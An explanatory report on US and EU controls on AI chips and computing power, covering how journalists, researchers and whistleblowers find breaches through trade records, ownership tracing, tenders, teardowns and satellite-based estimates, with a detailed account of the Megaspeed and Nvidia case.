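# Protecting independent investigators who monitor compliance with AI compute controls

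## What AI compute controls are and who checks them

AI compute controls are legal rules that limit the chips or computing power people can use for artificial intelligence, or require them to report it. The best-known are US export controls, which forbid anyone to send listed chips to certain countries or buyers without a licence. The US government introduced them in October 2022, chiefly to slow China's military use of AI, and has revised them several times since. Government agencies check whether companies comply, and companies also run their own checks. Journalists, researchers and insiders look for breaches too, and have found some, though they have no official power to investigate.

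### Why the rules aim at chips

Building an advanced AI model takes data, algorithms and a great deal of computation. Data and algorithms can be copied across a border in seconds, but the chips that do the computation are physical objects that have to be made, shipped and installed. An inspector can count them at any of those stages.

Few companies make AI chips. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, designs its chips and pays TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, to produce them, so a rule that binds those two firms covers much of the world's supply. Buyers also need chips in bulk. Several large Chinese internet companies had recently obtained about 10,000 of Nvidia's H200 processors each, according to a November 2026 Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Orders of that size leave evidence such as invoices and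 cargo, and the buildings that house the chips use a lot of electricity.

Ordinary chips are much harder to contain than AI chips. AI processors make up a small share of the nearly one trillion chips the industry sells each year (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*), and most of the rest are cheap parts for cars and appliances. An analysis by Ukraine's anti-corruption agency found 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons, 72 percent of US origin. Controls on AI chips also have limits. Manufacturers know how many leave the factory, but nobody keeps a public register of where each one goes after the first sale.

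### What a rule looks like

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls. It classifies AI chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the trillions of operations a chip can perform per second at its theoretical peak, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. In October 2023 BIS set the threshold for its strictest category at 4,800. It also added a second test, which divides TPP by the chip's area, so that designers could not avoid the threshold by splitting the same computing power across several smaller chips.

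Exporters need a licence to send a chip above the threshold to a restricted destination, and their chances of getting one depend largely on the review policy. BIS either applies a presumption of denial, which means it starts from a refusal, or weighs each application case by case. On 15 January 2026 it moved one class of chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in mainland China and Macau. The rule, in the Federal Register (2026), covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as the H200 and AMD's MI325X.

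The written conditions are strict. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received. The buyer must screen the chips' remote users, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before export. The presumption of denial still applies when someone re-exports the same chips to China from a third country or sells them to a Chinese company's subsidiary elsewhere.

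The US government approved ten Chinese buyers, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November the company told investors that it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why. China had by then restricted imports, and Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. Because of these licensed sales, an H200 in a Chinese data centre is no longer a strong sign of a breach on its own, and an outsider has to establish how it got there.

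The newest rule covers chips that never enter China. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the exporter has "knowledge" that the centre will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. (In export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so not asking doesn't exempt a seller.) Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total of 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H200s, at one site or across several linked ones. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops run, are exempt.

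The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American or has an American parent company. It also formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS never enforced. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may change. Unusually, BIS (2026) attributed the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

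The extent of BIS's authority to regulate chip rentals, as opposed to exports, is contested. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would expressly give the agency authority to regulate rentals. The November rule's restrictions depend on the chip and what its holder does with it, and Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. An investigator who finds that a Chinese company rented chips in Malaysia in 2025 has therefore not necessarily found a breach.

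The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates computation instead of hardware. A developer whose general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and the law presumes that the model carries "systemic risk", which brings extra duties on testing and incident reporting. A cluster of 10,000 H200s would pass that total in about twelve days at its theoretical peak, or in a month at 40 percent of peak, which is closer to what real training runs achieve. A data centre just under the American rental threshold would need more than a year. There is no shipment to inspect, and the compute figure comes first from the developer, although the Commission can request documents and classify a model on its own initiative.

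### The official checkers

BIS pursues civil cases against companies that break the export rules. The Justice Department prosecutes wilful breaches as crimes, and customs officers can hold suspicious cargo at the port. Another guide for companies, Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, lists cargo detentions, end-use checks and whistleblower reports among the ways a case begins.

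In an end-use check, an official visits a foreign buyer to see whether the goods are there and whether the buyer uses them as promised. BIS (2025) called these visits a critical element of its work. In June 2025, it had only 12 export control officers posted abroad to make them and was asking Congress for 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Those 12 covered every product that BIS controls, not only AI chips.

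The agency as a whole has grown from 403 funded positions in fiscal year 2013 to 585 in 2024, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Congress gave it $235 million for fiscal 2026, an increase of 23 percent, and the agency wants $450 million for 2027, according to Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). The requested budget would pay for 1,077 positions, including 290 more enforcement agents, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. A Senate committee bill would provide $414.2 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, but the bill is not law. Besides limited funding, the agency has faced licensing delays, departing staff and a lack of policy direction, according to Bloomberg Law's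 *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026).

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each criminal violation. In civil cases, BIS can impose a fine of up to $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that penalties before the Trump administration had been "anemic" (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). Gerut counted nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology in the twelve months to May 2026.

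Most of that total came from two settlements, neither of which concerned AI chips. BIS said Applied Materials had illegally shipped $126 million of chip-making equipment to China, and the company paid $252 million, the legal maximum of twice the shipments' value. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, agreed to pay $95 million to BIS and further sums to the Justice Department. The total is therefore weak evidence about how well the controls on AI chips are enforced.

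Sellers are responsible for much of the daily checking. BIS expects them to notice when a customer has no history in computing, when its building lacks the power and cooling for the servers it has ordered, or when someone outside the deal pays the bill. These checks stop some orders. Prosecutors allege that a supplier's compliance controls caused one $170 million purchase of 750 servers to collapse. Nvidia says that its own due diligence has led to prosecutions. *NVIDIA Establishes Export Control Committee Following Jensen Huang Resignation* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the company set up a committee in November 2026 to oversee its trade compliance team.

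A seller also earns money on every order it approves, so compliance checks should not be left to sellers. CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed* (2026) reports that lawmakers and state officials now question whether Nvidia itself skirted the rules, which is unproven. It also covers inquiries into the data-centre company Megaspeed.

### How chips get past the rules

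Diversion means moving legally sold chips to a buyer or country that is not allowed to have them. US prosecutors have repeatedly alleged much the same methods, and Morrison Foerster summarises three of the cases.

Smuggling usually begins with a front company, often a new one, which places the order to hide the real buyer's name. Prosecutors say one such firm in California was founded 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips it later shipped. The front company then shows the seller a fake contract or certificate from a supposed end user in a country where the chips could lawfully go at the time, such as Thailand or Malaysia. When the servers reach a warehouse, workers replace the maker's logo with an invented brand and declare the contents as ordinary goods; the court papers mention "adapters" and "contactor controllers". The shipment then goes to a freight forwarder in a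 third country, which is named on the export documents as the final customer and re-exports it to Hong Kong or mainland China. Payment comes from Chinese companies that appear nowhere in the shipping documents. Not every scheme uses every step; some skip the relabelling and rely on the false customer alone.

Chinese customers can also use chips without smuggling them, by renting computing power over the internet from a data centre outside China. An end-use check would find every chip at its declared location. Whether the rental breaks the November 2026 rule depends on who ultimately owns the customer and how much computing power it gets, and the contracts and access logs needed to determine this are seldom public.

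### Investigators without powers

An independent investigator is a journalist, researcher or insider who looks for breaches but has no enforcement powers. Journalists gather information from documents and people to publish it, and often promise to keep a source's name secret. Researchers who practise open-source intelligence (OSINT) use material that anyone may lawfully obtain, such as trade records, company filings and satellite images, so a sceptical reader can repeat their work. A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing to an authority, an employer or the public. Whistleblowers may have seen direct evidence, such as a false invoice, but they usually risk losing their jobs. A bill that senators introduced in 2025 would pay some of them a share of the fines that result from their reports. The roles overlap. For example, a reporter may confirm a whistleblower's tip with shipping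 records that an OSINT researcher has found.

Auditors work under contract and see only what the contract lets them see. The laboratory in the January 2026 rule is an example. It is not allowed to have a financial stake in the sale, but it only measures the chips' performance before they leave the United States and does not learn where they end up. Inspectors, such as BIS officers on an end-use check, act for a government and under its laws. Intelligence agencies collect information secretly, sometimes by methods that would be crimes for anyone else, and report to officials, who may never tell the public. Independent investigators cannot force anyone to let them in or hand over records. They can only publish their evidence or pass it to someone with the power to act.

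Independent investigators rely on sources, publishing platforms and data that others can take away. Insiders stop talking if they expect to be fired or doubt that a reporter can keep their names secret. A takedown notice, most often a copyright complaint under US law, can lead a platform to remove a video or article before any court has looked at the claim. Platforms can also suspend an investigator's account, and a data vendor can cut off the trade records needed for the next investigation. Finally, a company can sue. A strategic lawsuit against public participation (SLAPP) is a weak claim meant to burden a critic rather than to win, and a freelance researcher may run out of money long before a judge considers the merits.

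## How outside investigators find violations

A breach of the export rules has four parts: a controlled chip, a restricted buyer or destination, a date on which the rule applied, and no licence. Outsiders rarely have direct evidence of all four. US law keeps licence files confidential, for example, and smugglers' contracts are private. Investigators therefore establish some parts from records, objects or images and infer the rest.

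### Trade and customs records

Anyone who ships goods across a border declares the sender, recipient, description, value and date to customs. Several countries release these declarations, and data companies collect and sell them. Investigators search the descriptions for model names such as "A100" and "H100", two restricted Nvidia chips, then check whether the importer later sent similar goods onwards.

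All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an open-source research group, used this method to identify six shipments of those two models to two Chinese companies, worth $642,060 in total. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that tracks sanctions violations, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

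These sums are tiny next to the likely size of the trade. Epoch AI, in *Diversion and resale* (2026), estimated that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At $25,000 per H100, the price in one case on the research institute's list, $13.4 million buys about 540 chips, less than a tenth of one percent of that estimate. The gap exists partly because the search finds only shipments whose model was declared truthfully, so it misses a crate labelled "adapters". C4ADS warned that its counts almost certainly understate the problem.

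The method can also suggest violations that did not happen. "A100" on a form might be a clerk's shorthand for a server built to hold one, and the entry does not show whether the exporter had a licence.

For large shipments, the customs trail often ends legally in Southeast Asia, so shipping records alone may not show who uses the machines. The New York Times traced at least $5.6 billion of exports to the region from Aivres, a California server maker, between April 2024 and February 2026. More than $3 billion of that was computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100's. According to Asia Times, the reporters reviewed thousands of shipping records, corporate documents and supply contracts and visited several locations. They concluded that the servers ultimately served Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba. Reporters can also compare a company's imports with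 a count of the servers on its sites, as Bloomberg did for the data-centre company Megaspeed.

### Company registries and ownership

A company registry lists a firm's address, its directors and, in some countries, its shareholders. Companies listed on a stock exchange must disclose more. Investigators trace ownership upwards from the firm that bought the chips until they reach a person, a government or a shell company that discloses nothing.

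On 25 November 2026 CBS News published an investigation, *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026). C4ADS did the analysis at the broadcaster's request (Deutscher, 2026, *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners*). The evidence came from dozens of corporate filings and court records and a review of Nvidia's business relationships since 2023 (Faisal, 2026, *CBS Investigation*).

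One of the two companies is RiCloud AI, a data-centre firm in San Jose. Nvidia made it a partner in December 2025, about ten weeks after RiCloud was incorporated, and classifies sales to it as domestic in public filings. CBS traced RiCloud's ownership to Yuxing InfoTech, a Hong Kong-listed company based in Shenzhen. CBS also looked at the firm's customers. One of them, a Taiwanese company known for importing whisky, had signed a $120 million agreement to lease 300 Nvidia servers, though its profit the year before was $609,000.

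The other company is Aivres, the exporter in the New York Times investigation. It used to share the name of its Chinese parent, Inspur. In March 2023, the US government put Inspur on its Entity List, a register of organisations subject to trade restrictions. Aivres is not on the list and holds the highest tier of Nvidia partnership.

CBS established who owns the two companies and, in its summary, described China's "potential access" to the chips. Filings can't show whether any RiCloud server has served a restricted user. A whisky importer leasing $120 million of servers fits the warning signs that BIS tells sellers to look for, but companies sometimes change their line of business. US authorities have not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of violations, Kommersant reported in *CBS* (2026), and CBS did not accuse Nvidia of wrongdoing.

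Ownership tracing works best when the owner has no reason to hide. CBS News' *Nvidia "core" partner is part-owned by China, has links to its military* (2026), a follow-up published on 4 December, is about VSTECS, a Hong Kong technology wholesaler. According to Faisal's *Nvidia's Key Southeast Asia Partner Is Part-Owned by China, CBS Investigation Finds* (2026), CBS stressed that nobody had accused VSTECS of export violations and that the company discloses its ties to Beijing in its own stock exchange filings. A smuggler would use a shell company with a nominee director, and investigators could trace the ownership no further.

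### Tender notices and resale listings

Chinese universities and state institutes publish notices of many of their purchases, and the notices sometimes name the exact chip. Investigators at C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents for a joint investigation with the New York Times. WireScreen (2026), a company that sells data on Chinese firms, matched 54 purchases by one AI research institution with the ownership records of its suppliers.

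A procurement notice can be a request for bids or the announcement of a winner. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), a fact sheet on purchases between July 2025 and January 2026, labels each example accordingly. A state telecommunications institute had awarded a contract for four A100s. Shanghai Maritime University had only requested bids for two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards, so its notice is evidence that it wanted the chips but not that it received them.

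Even a completed purchase does not show when the chips were imported. Reuters reported in 2024 that ten Chinese organisations had acquired restricted Nvidia chips inside servers made by Super Micro, Dell and Gigabyte (summarised in TechNode, 2024). The purchases came after the US tightened its rules in late 2023, but Reuters could not determine whether the sellers had bought their stock before then. Nvidia replied that the tenders specified products that were widely available before the restrictions. This is a serious objection to using any single 2024 tender as evidence of a violation, but it weakens each year and does not apply to chips released after the controls.

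Counts also depend on how investigators treat missing names. In one count, The Wire China, a news magazine, included contracts in which the purchaser's name was redacted, reasoning that redaction generally points to a sensitive, state-controlled organisation. This is a reasonable guess, though a critic could fairly ask for the total without those contracts.

Resale listings are easier to find than shipping documents or photographs of the goods, but they are weaker evidence, because several brokers can advertise the same stock and some may have none. In July 2024, Wall Street Journal reporters counted more than 70 distributors of restricted Nvidia chips on online marketplaces and spoke to 25 of them. A month later, the New York Times found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell the chips and spoke to 11. One trader showed the New York Times evidence of a $103 million shipment of more than 2,000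 chips from Hong Kong, according to The Decoder, a German site that covers AI. There was no evidence that the chips on these markets came directly from Nvidia.

### Field reporting and purchases

Documents rarely explain how a chip passes from one hand to the next, so some reporters go and ask. The most detailed public example is a film of about three and a half hours that Gamers Nexus, an American YouTube channel known for testing computer hardware, released in 2025. (YouTube took it down that August after a copyright complaint.)

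Steve Burke, the channel's editor, described his method to ChinaTalk, a podcast on China and technology. He divided the supply chain into roles and tried to find one person in each: a user, a middleman, a smuggler who supplied the middlemen, and anyone who repaired or modified the cards. The hardest part was finding the first person. Burke emailed Vinci Chow, an academic at the Chinese University of Hong Kong who was mentioned in an old Reuters story. Chow used restricted chips and could not reveal his suppliers, but he suggested where to look. Burke then searched Alibaba, the Chinese trading site, for banned chips by name and wrote to the sellers, saying openly that he wanted to make a video. Most were puzzled, but two middlemen agreed.

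A film crew investigating chip smuggling spent three weeks in six cities in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan and bought a smuggled card, according to its entry for the Online Journalism Awards. People talked on camera largely because reselling these chips is not a crime in China. One trader did not know which of his cards were restricted. A repair shop that had no part in smuggling kept restricted chips in service by replacing cheap failed components and adding memory. Customs records would not have shown this work, so counting imports alone misses some of the supply.

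Buying a card is strong evidence that cards can be bought, but little evidence of how many are sold. Most of the people on film were small operators, and the case for large-scale diversion rests on something the crew could not film. Burke says he saw several of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems in a room at a testing firm in Taiwan, and that someone told him they were going to China. Viewers have only his word for this. Four or five interviewees also said that Nvidia ignores the trade, using the same Chinese idiom about keeping one eye open and one closed. This was their opinion, since none of them was in a position to know what Nvidia's managers knew.

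### Physical teardown

Controls also cover manufacturing. US sanctions have prevented TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei since September 2020. A laboratory can check who made a chip by buying a product that contains it and taking the product apart.

TechInsights, a Canadian firm that analyses semiconductors for paying clients, bought one of Huawei's Atlas 300T A2 accelerator cards and ground down its processor, according to heise online's *Surprise*. The processor was an Ascend 910B, one of Huawei's main AI chips. In October 2024, Bloomberg (2024) reported that TechInsights had found TSMC made the chip. TSMC said it had contacted the US Commerce Department on its own initiative and knew of no investigation into the company, according to TechNode (2024).

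This finding contradicted an earlier one. A chip enthusiast had published photographs of the circuits inside a 910B, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* attributed the processor to SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. Both could be right, because Huawei may have used two suppliers, and a laboratory that opens one or two cards learns only about those cards. Huawei told Bloomberg that the 910B did not exist, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*.

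A teardown can identify a chip's manufacturer but not the customer who ordered it. Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that TSMC had stopped supplying the Chinese chip designer Sophgo, which had ordered chips matching the one in the Huawei processor. Reuters could not determine how the chip got into the processor, and Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

Limited access to the evidence is another weakness. Bloomberg relied on unnamed people who described an unpublished analysis. TechInsights (2025) later confirmed that it had analysed the 910B, and released its first analyses of the next model, the 910C, to subscribers. Strom reported in *TSMC, Samsung components still found in Huawei's Ascend 910C* that the newer chip also contained foreign parts. Anyone with the money and a laboratory could check this work by repeating it on another card, which a reader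 cannot do with an anonymous tip.

### Satellite images and power data

Large AI data centres are hard to hide. The chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the buildings need cooling equipment, usually on the roof or alongside. They also need rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. All of this equipment is visible in commercial satellite images with a resolution of about 50 centimetres. These images cost roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, and coarser images are free.

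Images are useful for checking claims about construction. In April 2025 the company building a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations. The Federation concluded that the announcement was premature, but noted that the company might define "steel structures" differently. In Memphis, photographs taken from aircraft in 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, the data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI, where permits covered 15. The Federation called that a clear violation. By October a satellite image showed 12 turbines.

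Estimating the number of chips takes more steps. Colossus is a useful test because its size is public. xAI reports 200,000 chips, and the published power capacity is 300 megawatts (MW). The calculation below uses the formulas in Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

1. **Cooling to power.** Analysts count the cooling units and the fans on each, then compare them with the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. For Colossus this gives a total facility power of about 200 to 500 MW.
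2. **Power to computing equipment.** Some of the electricity goes to cooling and other losses. Epoch AI assumes that a site of this kind draws 1.4 times as much power at its peak as its computers do. Dividing by 1.4 leaves 143 to 357 MW.
3. **Equipment to chips.** Suppose that every chip is an H100. A standard server with eight of them draws up to 10.2 kilowatts (kW), or 1.275 kW per chip. Epoch AI adds 14 percent for networking and other equipment, which makes 1.45 kW.
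4. **Division.** The result is between 98,000 and 246,000 chips.

The true figure falls inside the range, but the range is wide and depends on a guess about the chip model. The next table repeats the calculation for B200s, the Blackwell chips in Nvidia's GB200 racks. Each is rated at 1.2 kW, or 2.09 kW with the overheads.

| Assumed chip | Power per chip, with overheads | If the site draws 200 MW | 300 MW | 500 MW |
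|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.45 kW | 98,000 | 147,000 | 246,000 |
| B200 | 2.09 kW | 68,000 | 103,000 | 171,000 |

An analyst who wrongly assumed the site used B200s would have gotten a range that excludes the right answer. Even a precise power figure can give a wrong estimate, since 300 MW and H100s give 147,000 chips, 26 percent too few. The site's gas turbines may supply power beyond the published figure, or its cooling may be more efficient than assumed. A cooling factor of 1.2 instead of 1.4 raises the estimate to 172,000.

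Epoch AI reports that its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. But it tuned the cooling model on sites where it had reference figures, so the error could be larger at an unfamiliar site in another country.

Small sites are a bigger problem for anyone checking compliance. The November 2026 rule on remote access applies from about 760 H200s. An H200 server uses about as much power as an H100 server, so 760 chips need only 1.1 MW, or 1.5 MW with cooling. A data centre just over the legal threshold could occupy part of an ordinary office building. The Federation restricted its study to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, more than thirty times that size. Epoch AI says it misses many sites below 100 MW, and estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 percent.

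Owners can also hide a large site from remote sensing, for example by building underground or pumping heat into a large body of water (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*). Some ordinary buildings are hard to assess from outside even when nobody is trying to hide them. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of its chips.

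Images also cannot identify who uses a data centre. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* entry covers a site that Google owns, yet it labels the likely user, Google DeepMind, "speculative". The Wall Street Journal found that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had access to 2,300 Blackwell chips in a Jakarta data centre. Tom's Hardware reported that lawyers called the arrangement legal, though this was before the November 2026 rule. Photographs of the building would have looked the same whether the customer was Indonesian or Chinese.

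### Errors and safeguards

The best-known dispute over outside reporting on server hardware concerns alleged sabotage rather than export controls. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek, citing anonymous sources, reported that Chinese spies had hidden tiny chips on motherboards made for the American company Supermicro, and that Apple and Amazon had discovered them. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro issued detailed denials, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt them. Supermicro later announced that an outside firm had tested its boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by the story and published a follow-up in 2021. Nobody has publicly produced one of the chips, so the central claim remains unproven.

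Epoch AI made a different kind of mistake with Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin. Its analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. They later discovered the error and described it in their public methodology. They could catch it because the calculation had visible steps and they could compare its result with the size of the building, while readers of the 2018 story had no equivalent way to check it.

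Investigators lower the risk of error by looking for a second, independent source. For a data centre in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six estimates of the power per building, which ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. In November 2026, Bloomberg matched an account from a person familiar with a purchase of Dell servers by Aperia, a Singapore partner of Nvidia, to Chinese government filings that linked the machines to a Shanghai AI company. Bloomberg did not say how the equipment was acquired, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese Filings Link Nvidia Partner's Dell Servers to Shanghai AI Firm* (2026).

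Outside investigations can be less independent than they appear. CBS took its export figures for Aivres from the New York Times, so the two investigations are one source for those numbers. The same chips can also be counted twice, once from a newspaper report on resale and again from an indictment for diversion. Epoch AI acknowledged this risk in its smuggling estimate. It assumed that about 80 percent of the reporting it relied on was accurate, with a range of 61 to 94 percent. That figure is a judgement, because courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations.

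Right of reply means putting the allegation to its subject before publication and printing the answer. It protects the subject, and it can change what the evidence means. For example, Nvidia's point about older stock is the main reason to read the 2024 tenders cautiously. Neither VSTECS nor Nvidia answered CBS's requests for comment on the December story, but companies under investigation often have legal reasons to say nothing, so silence is weak evidence of a violation.

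Publishing the data lets other people find mistakes the investigator missed. Epoch AI offers its data-centre records as a free download, according to its *Overview*, and C4ADS provides the procurement records behind its fact sheet on request. Reporters who depend on an insider usually can't share as much, because a document detailed enough to convince a sceptic may also let an employer identify who leaked it.

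## How far enforcement depends on outsiders

The case for protecting independent investigators is strongest if enforcement would fail without them. The argument that it would has four premises:

1. Breaches of compute controls are hidden, so somebody has to look for them.
2. The official checkers lack the staff to look, or the independence to act on what they find.
3. Outsiders hold evidence that officials lack or will not use.
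4. Publishing that evidence changes what officials do.

### Hidden breaches and overstretched agencies

People who handle smuggled goods may know very little about them. Operation Gatekeeper was a US investigation of a network that bought Nvidia chips for Chinese customers. Fox (2025), a BIS agent, wrote in *Criminal Complaint* that the orders one logistics company received typically gave only the number, weight and dimensions of the pallets.

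That network tried to buy about 7,000 chips, roughly one percent of the 660,000 H100s' worth of computing power that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. The Department of Justice (2026) counts 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, over goods worth "billions of dollars". At $25,000 a chip, the smuggled chips would be worth $16.5 billion by Epoch AI's central estimate and more than $7 billion by its lowest. The comparison is a little circular, because Epoch AI drew partly on press reports and court papers, but officials have probably brought charges over only a minority of the trade.

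Few people dispute that BIS is short of staff. Nearly 20 percent of its employees have left, and slower reviews have cut the number of licences it processes by about a quarter, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee that new agents would pay for themselves through fines (Mollenkamp, *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*). An official asking for money has a reason to stress the shortage, but the staff losses are real. In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had forced out two officials who worked on limiting China's technological advances (cited in The Wire China).

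Independence is harder to judge. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that has written about conflicts of interest at the Commerce Department, points out that Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm Lutnick used to run, received more than $39 million in penalties from financial regulators between 2011 and 2024. Those penalties were unrelated to export controls, and a secretary's business history is weak evidence of how his department handled a particular case. The Megaspeed investigation is a better test of independence.

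### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, began as the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese games and cloud computing company partly owned by China's central government. It became a separate business in 2023. Its chip purchases would have been illegal if it had still been a Chinese subsidiary, so the case depends on who controls the company and where the chips went. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws. No charges against it or Nvidia had been reported by 11 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

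By the government's account, the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring detected suspicious activity. That September, a BIS official visited a Malaysian data centre that held Megaspeed's equipment. Three people familiar with the visit told The New York Times that officials were concerned that Nvidia products were still in boxes (*A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, 2025). Some companies show their stock to an inspector and then ship it elsewhere. US officials later raised their concerns with Singapore, Malaysia and Nvidia.

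**May and June 2025.** Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean police also carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

In August 2025, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the Commerce agents on the Megaspeed case to say that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them about it. The agents declined to meet Teter and forwarded the emails to Kessler. A Commerce official said Kessler told them to keep following procedure strictly. Some officials still thought the contact had breached procedure and could taint the case, and the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work. The New York Times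 reported these events in November 2026, and *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises that report.

The accounts differ on how routine this was. The two departments said the move to Justice followed from the June inspection, and mentioned neither a pause nor Nvidia's lawyer. YAC News reported in *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) that after Teter called Kessler, investigators were told to clear contact with Nvidia through Kessler. Commerce has not said who gave the instruction.

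The New York Times published its first Megaspeed story on 9 October 2025. In an interview excerpted in *How the NY Times broke its NVIDIA story* (Roush, 2026), its reporters said they had begun in August, after hearing talk in technology circles about a company they did not know. They found a LinkedIn photograph of Jensen Huang beside Alice Huang at an industry party, and did much of their research in Chinese. Ana Swanson, one of the reporters, considered the decisive evidence to be a set of trade records that traced huge shipments of Blackwell chips from California to Malaysia.

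They then visited sites in four countries, reviewed company registrations, photographs and videos, and interviewed more than 30 people. ImportGenius, a trade-data platform, supplied records of more than 200 shipments, worth nearly $2 billion, to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. The subsidiary's address on those records was a dilapidated storefront with a construction company's sign. More than half a dozen people, including current and former officials, spoke anonymously about the government's inquiry and said officials suspected, without conclusive evidence, that some chips had gone on to China.

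Nvidia replied that there was no evidence anyone had smuggled its chips into China. It said Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders, and that Nvidia staff had visited that week and found "a small commercial cloud". Commerce would not confirm or deny an investigation. Singapore's police said they were investigating Megaspeed over local laws.

Malaysian trade records for November 2025 list Megaspeed as the importer of at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million. Bloomberg reported this a year later. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) compares the report with Nvidia's statement that its block on sales to Megaspeed began in June 2025 and never lapsed. Nvidia says the Commerce Department has since let it send Megaspeed parts and replacement components. One guess is that partners delivered machines Megaspeed had ordered before the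 block.

Bloomberg also found that Nvidia had told US officials that Megaspeed bought 50,000 fewer chips through hardware partners than it actually had. Nvidia told Washington it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they held no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment to Bloomberg on the two operators. It had said in November 2025 that its checks found everything where it should be, and in December that it had checked more warehouses holding the missing equipment.

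In November 2026 the New York Times reported that Jensen Huang had had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. The espionage claim is unproven, and China denies it. Nvidia's board opened an investigation and Jensen Huang resigned, but by 23 November the company had announced his reinstatement.

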